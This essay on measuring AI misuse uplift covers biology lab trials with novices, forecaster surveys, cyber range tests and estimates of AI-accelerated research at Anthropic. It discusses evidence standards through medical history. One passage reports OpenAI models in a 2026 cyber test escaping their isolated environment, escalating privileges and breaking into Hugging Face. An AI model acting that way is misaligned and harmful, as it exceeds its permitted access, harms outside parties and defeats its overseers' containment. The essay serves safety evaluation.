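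The remaining explanation is that benchmarks overstate how useful a model is to a beginner. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in technical language that a novice wouldn't know how to use. Some of what participants reported fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to think the models were helping them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

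A third group, given weeks of practice with the models, could help show whether participants use the models poorly or the benchmarks overstate how useful the models are. If practised users did much better, inexperience would be the main obstacle, and it should shrink as people get used to AI. If they did no better, the benchmarks would be measuring something of limited use in a laboratory.

### Newer models and more time

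The laboratory trial started with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. Participants got GPT-5 only on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so neither had long to affect the result. The trial therefore can't rule out uplift from the much stronger models of 2026.

The kinds of mistakes the models made give some reason to expect a different result. If wrong DNA sequences held people back, a model that gets them right could remove an obstacle, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools specialised for biology make fewer such errors. Higher scores alone are not a good reason, since the models of mid-2025 already outscored experts on benchmarks.

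A motivated attacker would also have more than eight weeks and could study in the evenings, which the trial's rules prohibited. But more time would help both groups, and an eight-week trial can't show whether it would increase or reduce the uplift. In cell culture, the internet group might catch up if the models mainly helped people work faster. On the harder tasks, the AI group's lead in the intermediate steps might turn into more completions.

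Unlike an attacker, the internet group also couldn't post on online forums or email anyone for advice, though they could read the forums. Letting both groups ask other people for help would make the trial more realistic. It would probably reduce the measured uplift, because people could provide some of the help that a model gives.

### Novices or experts

Some biosecurity researchers think that novices are the wrong people to test. An expert knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so she may benefit from a better model long before a novice does. If so, trials with novices could keep finding little effect even after models had begun to help trained people. History gives this concern some support. For instance, Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, included trained scientists.

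The main argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause mass death if given the means. A population of 300 million would then include about 300 such people, while the expected number among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology would be 0.2. Novices who want to cause harm would outnumber experts who do by about 1,500 to one. Access to a model would have to raise an expert's chance of success by 1,500 times as many percentage points as a novice's for the two groups to add equally to the expected number of successful attacks. The difference could be that large, because the increase for a novice may be almost zero.

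Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more from using the models for cell culture. But their laboratory trial can't settle the dispute, because all the participants were close to beginners.

Trials with experts would be harder to run. Luca Righetti, the METR researcher who worked on the laboratory trial, writes that experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer oversight because it could be misused. He wants researchers to start piloting designs now.

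Experts also differ much more in skill than beginners do, so two small groups of experts could be unequal from the start. One solution is to have each expert do one task with the model and a similar one without it, in random order, and compare the two results. This works only if the tasks are equally difficult and doing the first doesn't help much with the second.

### Proposed criteria for uplift studies

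Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that the task in a laboratory study should be safe, difficult enough that few people finish it without AI, representative of the threat model, divided into separate segments, and possible to score objectively. If most people can do the task without AI, the study can't show much uplift. But the task can also be too hard, as in the Active Site trial, where almost nobody in either group finished.

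A trial can collect data on the whole job from everyone if it lets people attempt each segment even after failing an earlier one. In the Active Site trial, people had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and many never reached that step.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that uplift studies should aim for detailed description instead of formal hypothesis tests, because people and settings vary too much. Close observation can reveal how a model helps or misleads someone, as in the red button example. But a developer with a threshold to apply still needs an estimate of how much access changes people's results, with an interval that reflects its uncertainty.

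*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal procedure, developed at Amazon with outside specialists, for evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift. Before collecting any data, researchers must decide who counts as a non-expert, which weapons and stages of an attack the study covers, and how large a difference counts as material uplift. In biology, for example, a non-expert has taken at least one relevant college course but hasn't finished a degree in the subject.

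Uplift is material if the difference is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons and is at least 10% of the scale. Both conditions must hold when people write a plan from scratch with the model and also when they use the model to improve a plan they wrote without it.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on a model that Amazon had not yet released. They had 527 participants write attack plans, which nobody carried out, and experts graded the plans without knowing which ones a model had helped with. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when the team retested it. The lack of material uplift in biology is another reason not to generalise from the large gains on Zhang and colleagues' biology questions.

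The rule is better at establishing material uplift than at ruling it out, because a study with too few participants will usually find no material uplift even if the model helps a lot. Ruling it out would require the upper end of the interval to be below the 10-percentage-point margin. The Active Site trial would meet that requirement on its main outcome, where the upper end is about seven points. But only 6.6% of the internet group finished the core sequence, so a model could more than double the completion rate without the change counting as material.

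### Regular trials and quicker tests

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or roughly $12,000 per participant. In his essay for METR, Righetti puts the cost of two well-known biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. He considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle to such trials than money.

The trials are also too slow for developers to run one before every release, so Righetti proposes running them separately from releases, perhaps twice a year, with each trial covering several models. Developers would keep running quick tests on every new model, and the trials would show whether those tests still predict what people can do. Under this schedule, a developer might offer a model for a few months before a trial shows that it helps attackers more than anyone had thought. Righetti considers this tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten the safeguards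 later. Waiting for a later trial isn't an option for a model whose weights are public, because nobody can recall them.

He also writes that adding another model to a trial is straightforward, since most of the costs are fixed. That's true if everyone in the AI group can use all the models, as in the Active Site trial, but such a trial can't show which model helped. Comparing models would require a separate group for each. If about 6.6% of people finish without AI, each group would need roughly 350 people for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Using an intermediate step as the main outcome would require fewer people, because effects are easier to detect when about half of the participants succeed, but reaching that step is less direct evidence that someone could finish the job.

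Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest building new quick tests from the trials. Researchers would run one large study, find exactly where a model helps people past an obstacle, and turn those moments into test questions with the same text, pictures and sound. They could put these questions to every new model within days. The questions would reflect what novices need much better than questions written by experts. But they would need regular updating, because people may get stuck in different places as they get better at using AI.

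## Whether the effect is large enough to matter outside the test

A trial can leave little doubt that a model helps people even if the effect is too small to worry about. Suppose 52% of 10,000 novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help, and 50% of another 10,000 complete it without the model. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about once in 200 trials, so the result is statistically significant. It matters in practice only if two extra successes per hundred people would noticeably change the risk of harm, and the trial can't show whether they would. A small trial, on the other hand, can miss an effect that would matter a great deal.

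### From success rates to expected harm

The simplest risk model multiplies four numbers:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success per attempt × damage per success

An attack usually takes several steps. If the steps are independent, an attempt's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose ten people a year each make one attempt at an attack that would kill 100,000 people. Each has a 20% chance of working out a sound plan, a 2% chance of getting the materials and a 5% chance of doing the laboratory work. One attempt in 5,000 then succeeds, which means about one successful attack every 500 years. If a model gives all ten a sound plan, the success rate rises fivefold, to one in 1,000. Expected deaths rise from 200 a year to 1,000, even though 999 attempts in 1,000 still fail.

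This arithmetic treats the steps as unrelated, so the difficulty of the other steps doesn't reduce the relative gain. But the same people tend to have several of the things an attack requires, and the gain is then smaller when the other steps are hard. Suppose 200 of 1,000 would-be attackers could plan the attack and 20 could get the materials. If the two abilities are unrelated, about 4 people have both, and a model that plans for everyone raises that number to 20. But people who can get the materials have often worked in a laboratory, so they may be able to plan already. If all 20 can, the model gives a plan to 800 more people, but none of them can get the materials, so the risk doesn't change.

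The bottleneck differs between actors. CSIS describes actors as already having some of the resources they need, such as expertise, money, equipment or official authority. A model can supply missing information, but not enriched uranium. In biology, one study found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But the Active Site trial found no significant effect on whether novices completed the laboratory work. A model may therefore help someone write a better protocol without helping them much overall, if they can't carry out the next step.

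The same gain could matter much more to a trained person. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers used AI to design viruses that infect only bacteria. They made nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The project required experts, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, so it is weak evidence of what novices could do. An insider at a well-equipped laboratory already has most of those things. In an interview with RAND, an American research organisation, the biologist Steph Guerra says that getting information from a model is one small step on a long pathway and that testing the risk from end to end is very hard.

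A risk model can't make up for missing measurements. If each of the four numbers could be wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of nine. Relative changes are easier to estimate. If an AI model affects only the chance of success, the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage cancel out. But a developer deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost needs the absolute change, which depends on all four numbers.

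### What forecasters made of the laboratory trial

One way to fill in the missing numbers is to ask people for their best guesses. Parry, Williams and colleagues did this for the Forecasting Research Institute in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before the results of the Active Site trial came out, they surveyed 77 people about it: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They then asked how various results would change the risk of a major outbreak.

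| Share of novices finishing the core tasks | Internet only | AI models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts of how many novices would succeed, although they expected the smallest relative benefit from the models. Each group had so few people that the differences between groups are only suggestive.

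For the outbreak question, forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an attack or a laboratory accident, that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3%. The trial's result surprised most of the 65 people who answered a second survey. After learning it, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell only slightly, to 0.2%.

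Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the novices with AI models finished and 5% of those without, a fivefold uplift, the median outbreak forecast was 0.7%. It was 0.3% if only 5% of the AI group finished, and 1.3% if half did.

These three answers lie close to a straight line:

outbreak risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × (share of novices who finish with AI)

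On this rough reading, forecasters attribute about 0.2 percentage points of the risk to causes that novices' laboratory skills don't affect, such as accidents and state programmes. That would explain why multiplying novices' success by five only slightly more than doubles the total risk. But the formula describes three medians, and it may not match any individual forecaster's reasoning.

An increase of 0.4 percentage points is practically significant if the forecasts are even roughly right. For an outbreak that only just met the definition, it would mean 400 more expected deaths in a year, or $4 billion more in expected damage. Larger outbreaks would raise those figures.

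That is difficult to check. If the true risk in 2028 is 0.7%, the chance of a year without such an outbreak is 99.3%, and if it is 0.3%, the chance is 99.7%. A year without one would therefore barely favour one forecast over the other. The forecasters also disagreed widely. In the original survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a range of at least 200 to 1. Their answers were closer together in the second survey, but by then they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's result, so some of the agreement may come from people moving towards the middle.

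The rise from 0.3% to 0.7% also doesn't isolate the harm that novice uplift would cause, because forecasters who imagine a model that good at teaching laboratory work will probably imagine it helping experts too, and may raise their forecasts for that reason. The survey is decent evidence that informed people consider such trials relevant and expect other obstacles to offset much of the effect. But a developer can't use it to calculate how many deaths a given uplift would add.

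The forecasters also did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. They had just lowered these figures after overestimating the models of mid-2025. But Parry and colleagues note that models have improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected, so the new figures could be too low.

### Misuse cases without a denominator

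The number of people who would attempt an attack is among the least certain inputs to these estimates, but developers have some direct evidence about it from their users. In September 2026, Anthropic published a threat-intelligence report with five cases of misuse. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the report in a public reply to a critic, reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz, and wrote that the company had "seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse our models for bioweapons".

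A confirmed case shows that a certain kind of misuse happens. It can correct a threat model based on the assumption that nobody would try, and its details can show which requests to watch for. But five confirmed cases don't show how common misuse is, because nobody knows how many attempts Anthropic missed. Five cases suggest about ten attempts if Anthropic catches half of them, but about a hundred if it catches one in twenty. Calculating a rate would also require the number of users. The number of confirmed cases could double next year because more people misuse the model or because Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse.

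False alarms also make attempts harder to count. Amodei says that keeping missed cases very low requires accepting many false alarms, and that biologists joke about how restrictive Anthropic's filters are. Suppose a filter catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If ten of a million users are attackers, it flags about ten attackers and 1,000 innocent users. Investigators can narrow this group down, but "potential attempts" may still include people with legitimate reasons for asking.

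A blocked attempt also provides no evidence of uplift, since the model's answer never reached the user. The user might have failed even with the answer, or might have found the same help elsewhere. RAND found that removing the safeguards from models with public weights was cheap and easy, and that those models were about as capable as frontier ones. Blocking a request to Claude therefore may not end the attempt, and Anthropic would have no record of what the person did next.

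### A simulated network and real software

Cyberattacks face few of the physical obstacles that slow a biological attack. An attacker can also copy a model and repeat an attempt cheaply, so the number of attempts and the chance of success can rise together. Tests of a whole attack are therefore more informative for cyberattacks than for biological ones, although they still omit important factors.

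The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. A version saved later in the model's development completed them in 6 of 10.

The exact 95% interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10, so the two overlap widely. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of at least three successes in either direction would occur about 26% of the time. A 95% interval for the difference, using Wilson's method, goes from −12 to +60 percentage points, so the counts are statistically compatible with no improvement and with a very large one.

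For some decisions the uncertainty hardly matters. Whether the true success rate is 7% or 65%, the model can sometimes carry out the whole simulated attack by itself, so a defender who had counted on AI models getting stuck partway would have to change plans. Even at 7%, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

The 32 steps also show how a small gain at every step can matter more than a large gain at one. If every step were equally hard and independent, finishing 30% of the time would require a 96.3% success rate at each step, and finishing 60% of the time would require 98.4%. Those rates might look nearly the same on a test of separate skills, but over a long attack the difference doubles the completion rate.

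However, the range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. Real companies may have staff who watch for intruders, software that blocks suspicious programs, and procedures for cutting off an infected machine. If defenders had an independent 5% chance of noticing each step, an attacker would get through all 32 steps unnoticed only 19% of the time. At 10% per step, that would fall to 3%. Trying again would also be harder, because a failed attempt might prompt the company to fix the weakness. On the other hand, an attacker may finish before anyone reacts to an alarm. Nobody can infer a success rate against a well-defended company from 3 or 6 completions out of 10 in this range.

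OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra provided a different kind of evidence by finding previously unknown flaws in real software. This test overlaps with the dangerous task, because an attacker looking for a way in would have to find flaws of this kind. The findings therefore bear directly on OpenAI's decision to place Astra at its Critical level.

Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The flaw may be hard to exploit, or sit in a part of the program that outsiders can't reach. The effect on risk also depends on how many programs the model searched, what the search cost, and whether people or older models would soon have found the same flaws anyway. Like Anthropic's misuse cases, a list of discoveries without those figures has no denominator.

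The effect also depends on who finds the flaw, since the software's owner can repair it. According to CSIS, AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. A model that finds flaws faster might reduce successful attacks if defenders get it first and install patches promptly, but it could increase them if defenders are slow to do so.

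During an internal cyber test in July 2026, OpenAI's models went well beyond finding a flaw. They escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gained greater privileges and moved between systems. This is much stronger evidence that a model can get past a real company's defences than success on a simulated range would be, but a single incident doesn't show how often models would succeed elsewhere.

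### Looking for a control group in AI research

In AI research, the main concern is that models could help people build better models faster, so that dangerous capabilities arrive before developers have prepared safeguards. Measuring this speedup directly would require comparing a company with an otherwise identical one whose staff worked without AI, and no such company exists.

Even experiments on individuals have had measurement problems. METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower in early 2025, and began a larger study that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many programmers then declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who took part probably benefited less from the tools than those who declined, which would make the measured speed-up too low.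 Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably measure how long they spent on each task.

A later pilot avoided the problem by giving everyone a model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The comparison is causal, but it covers only one task with an easily measured goal and doesn't measure how much either model helped compared with no AI.

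Developers have more data on the share of work their models do, but this is a weaker proxy because the same share can reflect different changes in output. When a model writes 80% of a company's new code and the staff still write as much as before, the company produces five times as much code. But if the model writes only what the staff would have written themselves, total output stays the same.

Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks also leaves the effect on output unclear. If people had to do those tasks before and can now spend all that time on equally useful work, output rises by about 35% (1 / 0.74). If the company would have skipped many of the tasks without AI, the gain is smaller. The figure also leaves out any help Claude gives people on the other 74%.

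Reports of faster work are also hard to interpret. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double their estimate from a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, objecting to the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions.

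Suppose the 12-fold figure were accurate. The overall speed-up would still depend on how much of the work it applied to:

overall speed-up = 1 / ( (1 − c) + c / s )

where c is the share of working time that AI speeds up and s is the factor by which it does so. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the total speed-up is about 1.85. Even an infinitely fast model couldn't push it above 2. If AI affected 90% of the work, the total would be 5.7. Waiting for experiments to finish belongs to the part that faster staff may not shorten at all.

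Kwa (2026), a METR researcher's personal analysis, draws a stronger conclusion from code output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers always needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and spent half their time on the other work, code output could at most double. The eightfold rise suggests that they have found ways to use more code in their research. Assuming that each line is worth as much as before, Kwa calculates that researchers' output has more than doubled in every standard economic model considered.

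The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, which may not hold. Code takes much less effort to produce than it did, so people may now merge code that they wouldn't have bothered to write before. A reader commenting on the Kwa analysis suggests that companies may be testing more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Some of Kwa's colleagues also disagree with the conclusion.

Data from other companies' everyday work look much less dramatic. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models succeed 80% of the time on real internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks implied tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap may arise because the lengths are based on different people's time. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert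 in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. Real tasks are also less clearly specified, which could easily explain the remaining three- or fourfold gap.

Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that models can do long research projects unaided. They are weaker evidence that models don't speed up research, since a researcher who gives them many short tasks and corrects the failures may still save a lot of time. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mostly in this way, and that fully autonomous work contributes less.

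### Whether AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic

Researchers can use capability trends to estimate the overall effect without adding up individual tasks. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Researchers can compare how fast that number rose before and after AI became widely used in the company's research. The comparison matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress.

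In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible, according to Brinsa, but thought the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public version understated the speedup, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

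METR published its own estimate in November, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. Zvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

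These figures don't all concern the same models:

| Figure | What it describes | Models concerned |
|---|---|---|
| "Not yet by a factor of 2" | AI's effect on research speed | Those Anthropic had in mid-July |
| 1.97 | Acceleration implied by one indicator in the private report | The same |
| 1.7 | Growth of the index, from the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Excludes the newest internal models |
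| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of the index since October 2025 | Includes unreleased models up to "Model 4", trained in September and October |
| About 2 (1.3 to 3) | Overall pace on well-specified tasks | The company's progress as of October |
| 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) | Growth of the index, from the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | Published with Mythos 5.2, a variant of the earlier "Model 3" |

Zvi infers the links between the code names and Mythos 5.2 from the reports. If he is right, METR's highest-profile figure depends partly on a model newer than the one Anthropic released in November. But a growth rate describes a series of models, so the same model could appear in two different estimates.

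All the central estimates are close to two, and most of the disagreement is about whether the true value is above or below two, which the data can't settle. When Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times for the Mythos 5.2 card, 32 of the results were at least two. It still said that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold, while calling the assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the next day that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. These statements can both be true, since the threshold covers acceleration that Anthropic observes or expects.

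A faster trend and faster research caused by AI are also different things. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If the index is rising 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra pace is 0.9, and AI's part of it gives

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

METR's central figures are a total speedup of 1.9 times, with 80% of the increase due to AI. They imply that AI by itself had not yet doubled the pace. With the same 80% share, the total would have to be 2.25 for AI alone to have doubled it, which is well within METR's range.

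The 80% figure is hard to check because it comes from comparing two periods, without a control group. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that increased spending and other inputs explain much of it, and adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Epoch AI found faster progress across the industry on three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new technique can make scores rise faster even if AI did none of the research. METR also acknowledges that the years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks.

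The shape of the trend also matters, because a one-time jump raises capability once, while a steeper slope means each later level arrives sooner. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that the data also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. Anthropic had reported a one-time jump too, but it says in the Mythos 5.2 card that a change of slope now fits better. So few models have come out since October 2025 that one or two more could change the answer again.

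Outsiders can't do much to resolve this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies accelerate too. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

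Doubling the pace doesn't by itself double the risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which serves as an early warning. The practical effect of a faster pace depends on what else has to happen before a dangerous capability arrives. Suppose the capability is 24 months away at the old pace and a safeguard against it will take 15 months to build. At 1.3 times the old pace, the capability arrives after about 18 months. At 1.9 times, it arrives after less than 13, and at three times, after eight. METR's range therefore includes both a safeguard that is ready with three months to spare and one that is seven months late.

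## Whether action must wait for an explanation of the capability

METR measured a faster pace at Anthropic but could give only a very uncertain estimate of how much of the speedup AI had caused. AI researchers often measure a change before they can explain it, because developers often find out what a model can do only after training it. People who oppose a burdensome safety response can then object that nobody has explained the capability that prompted it.

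The objection can refer to several kinds of explanation. Suppose a new model is much better than its predecessor at finding flaws in banking software.

- An internal explanation describes how the model gets from the program's code to the flaw. This is mechanistic understanding.
- A training explanation describes why the new model improved. Its developer may have added examples of flawed code, for instance, or used more computing power.
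- The path to harm describes how the model's answer could lead to a loss. Someone learns of a flaw, writes an exploit, gets past the bank's defences and moves money. This is the threat model.

Withholding the model from the public works regardless of how the model finds flaws or where it got the skill. But the developer needs some idea of how the skill could lead to harm, because otherwise it couldn't tell this gain from a harmless one, such as an improvement at chess. A rough idea may be enough, such as "Criminals could find flaws before banks repair them", which names a harm and explains why a delay would help.

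### An argument for acting without an internal explanation

The case for acting can be set out in three lines:

1. A developer has good reason to respond if a harm is sufficiently probable and serious.
2. A model's behaviour can show that a harm is sufficiently probable and serious.
3. So a developer can have good reason to respond without an internal explanation or a training explanation.

Line 1 is incomplete, because the response also has to work. It must reduce the harm enough to justify its burden, which a filter that attackers can bypass in a minute doesn't do, however serious the harm. Testers can usually check whether it does from behaviour too, by having people seek the model's help with the safeguard on and with it off. Amazon did something similar when it retested its model's radiological uplift after adding safeguards.

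Line 2 is strongest for uplift, because a randomised trial can show that access to a model changed people's results without explaining what happens inside the model. *Turtles all the way down* (Buis and van Roosmalen, 2021) makes the same point about medical trials, where researchers can compare outcomes with and without a treatment even if they don't know its biological mechanism. The philosopher Jeremy Howick writes that such studies leave the mechanism mostly a "black box".

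However, a trial covers only a safe task. Its result is evidence about harm only when combined with a threat model, so line 2 is true only if people understand the path to harm reasonably well.

An explanation of the capability may still be worth having even if a developer doesn't need one before acting. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model would substantially help attackers, and would restrict it at anything above 10%. Studying the model's internals wouldn't change the decision if the results could move the estimate only to 15% or 60%. If they could bring it down to 2%, the study would be worth doing, and the developer could restrict the model in the meantime.

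### Cholera, childbirth and nickel

Medicine has often had to choose whether to act before a cause is explained. During London's cholera epidemic of 1854, the physician John Snow compared the customers of two water companies, one of which supplied grossly polluted water. The medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill reported in *The Environment and Disease* (1965) that in the opening weeks there were 71 deaths per 10,000 houses on the polluted supply and 5 per 10,000 on the cleaner one. The higher rate was still less than one death per hundred houses, but it was 14 times the lower rate. Robert Koch didn't isolate the bacterium until thirty years later. Hill thought that the wait hadn't really weakened Snow's case, though it had made the case harder to defend against critics.

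Snow is better known for getting the authorities to disable a pump on Broad Street. Buis and van Roosmalen credit this with restricting the epidemic, but that is doubtful because Snow acknowledged that cases had already fallen a great deal by then. The comparison of water companies is much better evidence.

Snow had a partial explanation of cholera. By 1849 he had proposed that people caught it by swallowing something from the waste of the sick, often in their water. He didn't know what the organism was or how it made people ill, but he could decide which water to avoid because he knew roughly how the disease spread.

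In Vienna, Semmelweis noticed that many more mothers died of infection in the clinic where medical students attended births than in the one run by midwives. The students examined women after practising autopsies. When the students moved to the other clinic, the higher death rate moved with them, and when staff disinfected their hands, far fewer mothers died. According to Buis and van Roosmalen, most leading obstetricians took another fifty years to accept this, and many women died as a result.

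The cases of Snow and Semmelweis show that someone can make a sound inference without knowing the biology. But people remember the two men because they were right, so their cases don't show how often such inferences are sound.

Hill proposed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal, such as its strength and whether other researchers have found it. One of the nine is biological plausibility, which he called helpful but "a feature I am convinced we cannot demand". What seems plausible depends on what biologists know at the time. For example, body lice spread typhus, but a nineteenth-century essayist whom Hill quoted thought it ridiculous that a ship's passenger could catch it from vermin on the bodies of the sick.

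Hill's most striking example is a nickel refinery in South Wales with about 1,000 workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, when national death rates predicted about one. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when the expected number was a fraction of one. Deaths from other causes were close to normal, and the excess cancer deaths were all among men who worked in the chemical processes. The refinery made changes in 1923, and no man who started work after that had developed nasal cancer. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, yet Hill did not hesitate to call this a grave industrial hazard.

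He ended the lecture by warning that all scientific work is incomplete, and that this doesn't entitle anyone to postpone action that existing knowledge appears to demand. But he wanted stronger evidence for measures that would impose more on people.

Snow, Semmelweis and Hill all had deaths to count. A developer worried about an engineered epidemic has only proxy tests and can't wait for an epidemic to get better data, so it has to rely more than they did on a stated path to harm. AI testers can, however, randomly assign who gets a model, an advantage Snow lacked because he couldn't choose who drank which water.

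### Whether causal claims need a mechanism

Some philosophers set a higher standard than Hill did. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that the health sciences rely on evidence of mechanisms as well as evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, states the thesis more exactly. To establish that A causes B, researchers normally have to establish two things:

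- A and B are correlated even after allowing for C, the set of other factors that might produce the correlation. In symbols, P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | C).
- Some mechanism exists by which A brings about B, and it can account for the correlation.

Williamson lists a dozen explanations for a correlation between A and B other than A causing B, such as chance, biased measurement, or B causing A. When the International Agency for Research on Cancer reviewed mobile phones, two large studies had found a correlation between the heaviest use and certain cancers. The evidence for a mechanism was weak, so the agency considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, but it did not rule out causation.

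Williamson stresses that the thesis requires only that a mechanism exists, not that anyone knows its details. Researchers therefore don't have to work out what happens inside an AI model, which would be very demanding. According to *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval*, a clinical study can itself provide evidence that a mechanism exists. A large, well-run uplift trial might therefore largely meet both conditions.

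It also matters which mechanism the thesis refers to, and Illari argues in *Mechanistic evidence* that the thesis's wording leaves this unclear. If the claim is that access to a model helps novices grow cells, the mechanism leads from the model's answer, through the novice, to the dish. An observer can watch much of this happen, as when the model points out signs of contamination, the novice throws the batch away, and the next batch grows. The model's internal workings are the mechanism for a different causal claim, about why the model gave that answer.

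Critics of the thesis argue that doctors seem to have accepted smoking as a cause of lung cancer on evidence that didn't establish a mechanism, as Michael Wilde notes in a summary of the debate. Defenders can reply that the evidence showed that some mechanism existed, even if nobody knew how it worked. That reply preserves the thesis but makes it much less useful to anyone who wants to delay a safety response until researchers can explain a model. Other critics argue that either kind of evidence can be enough alone.

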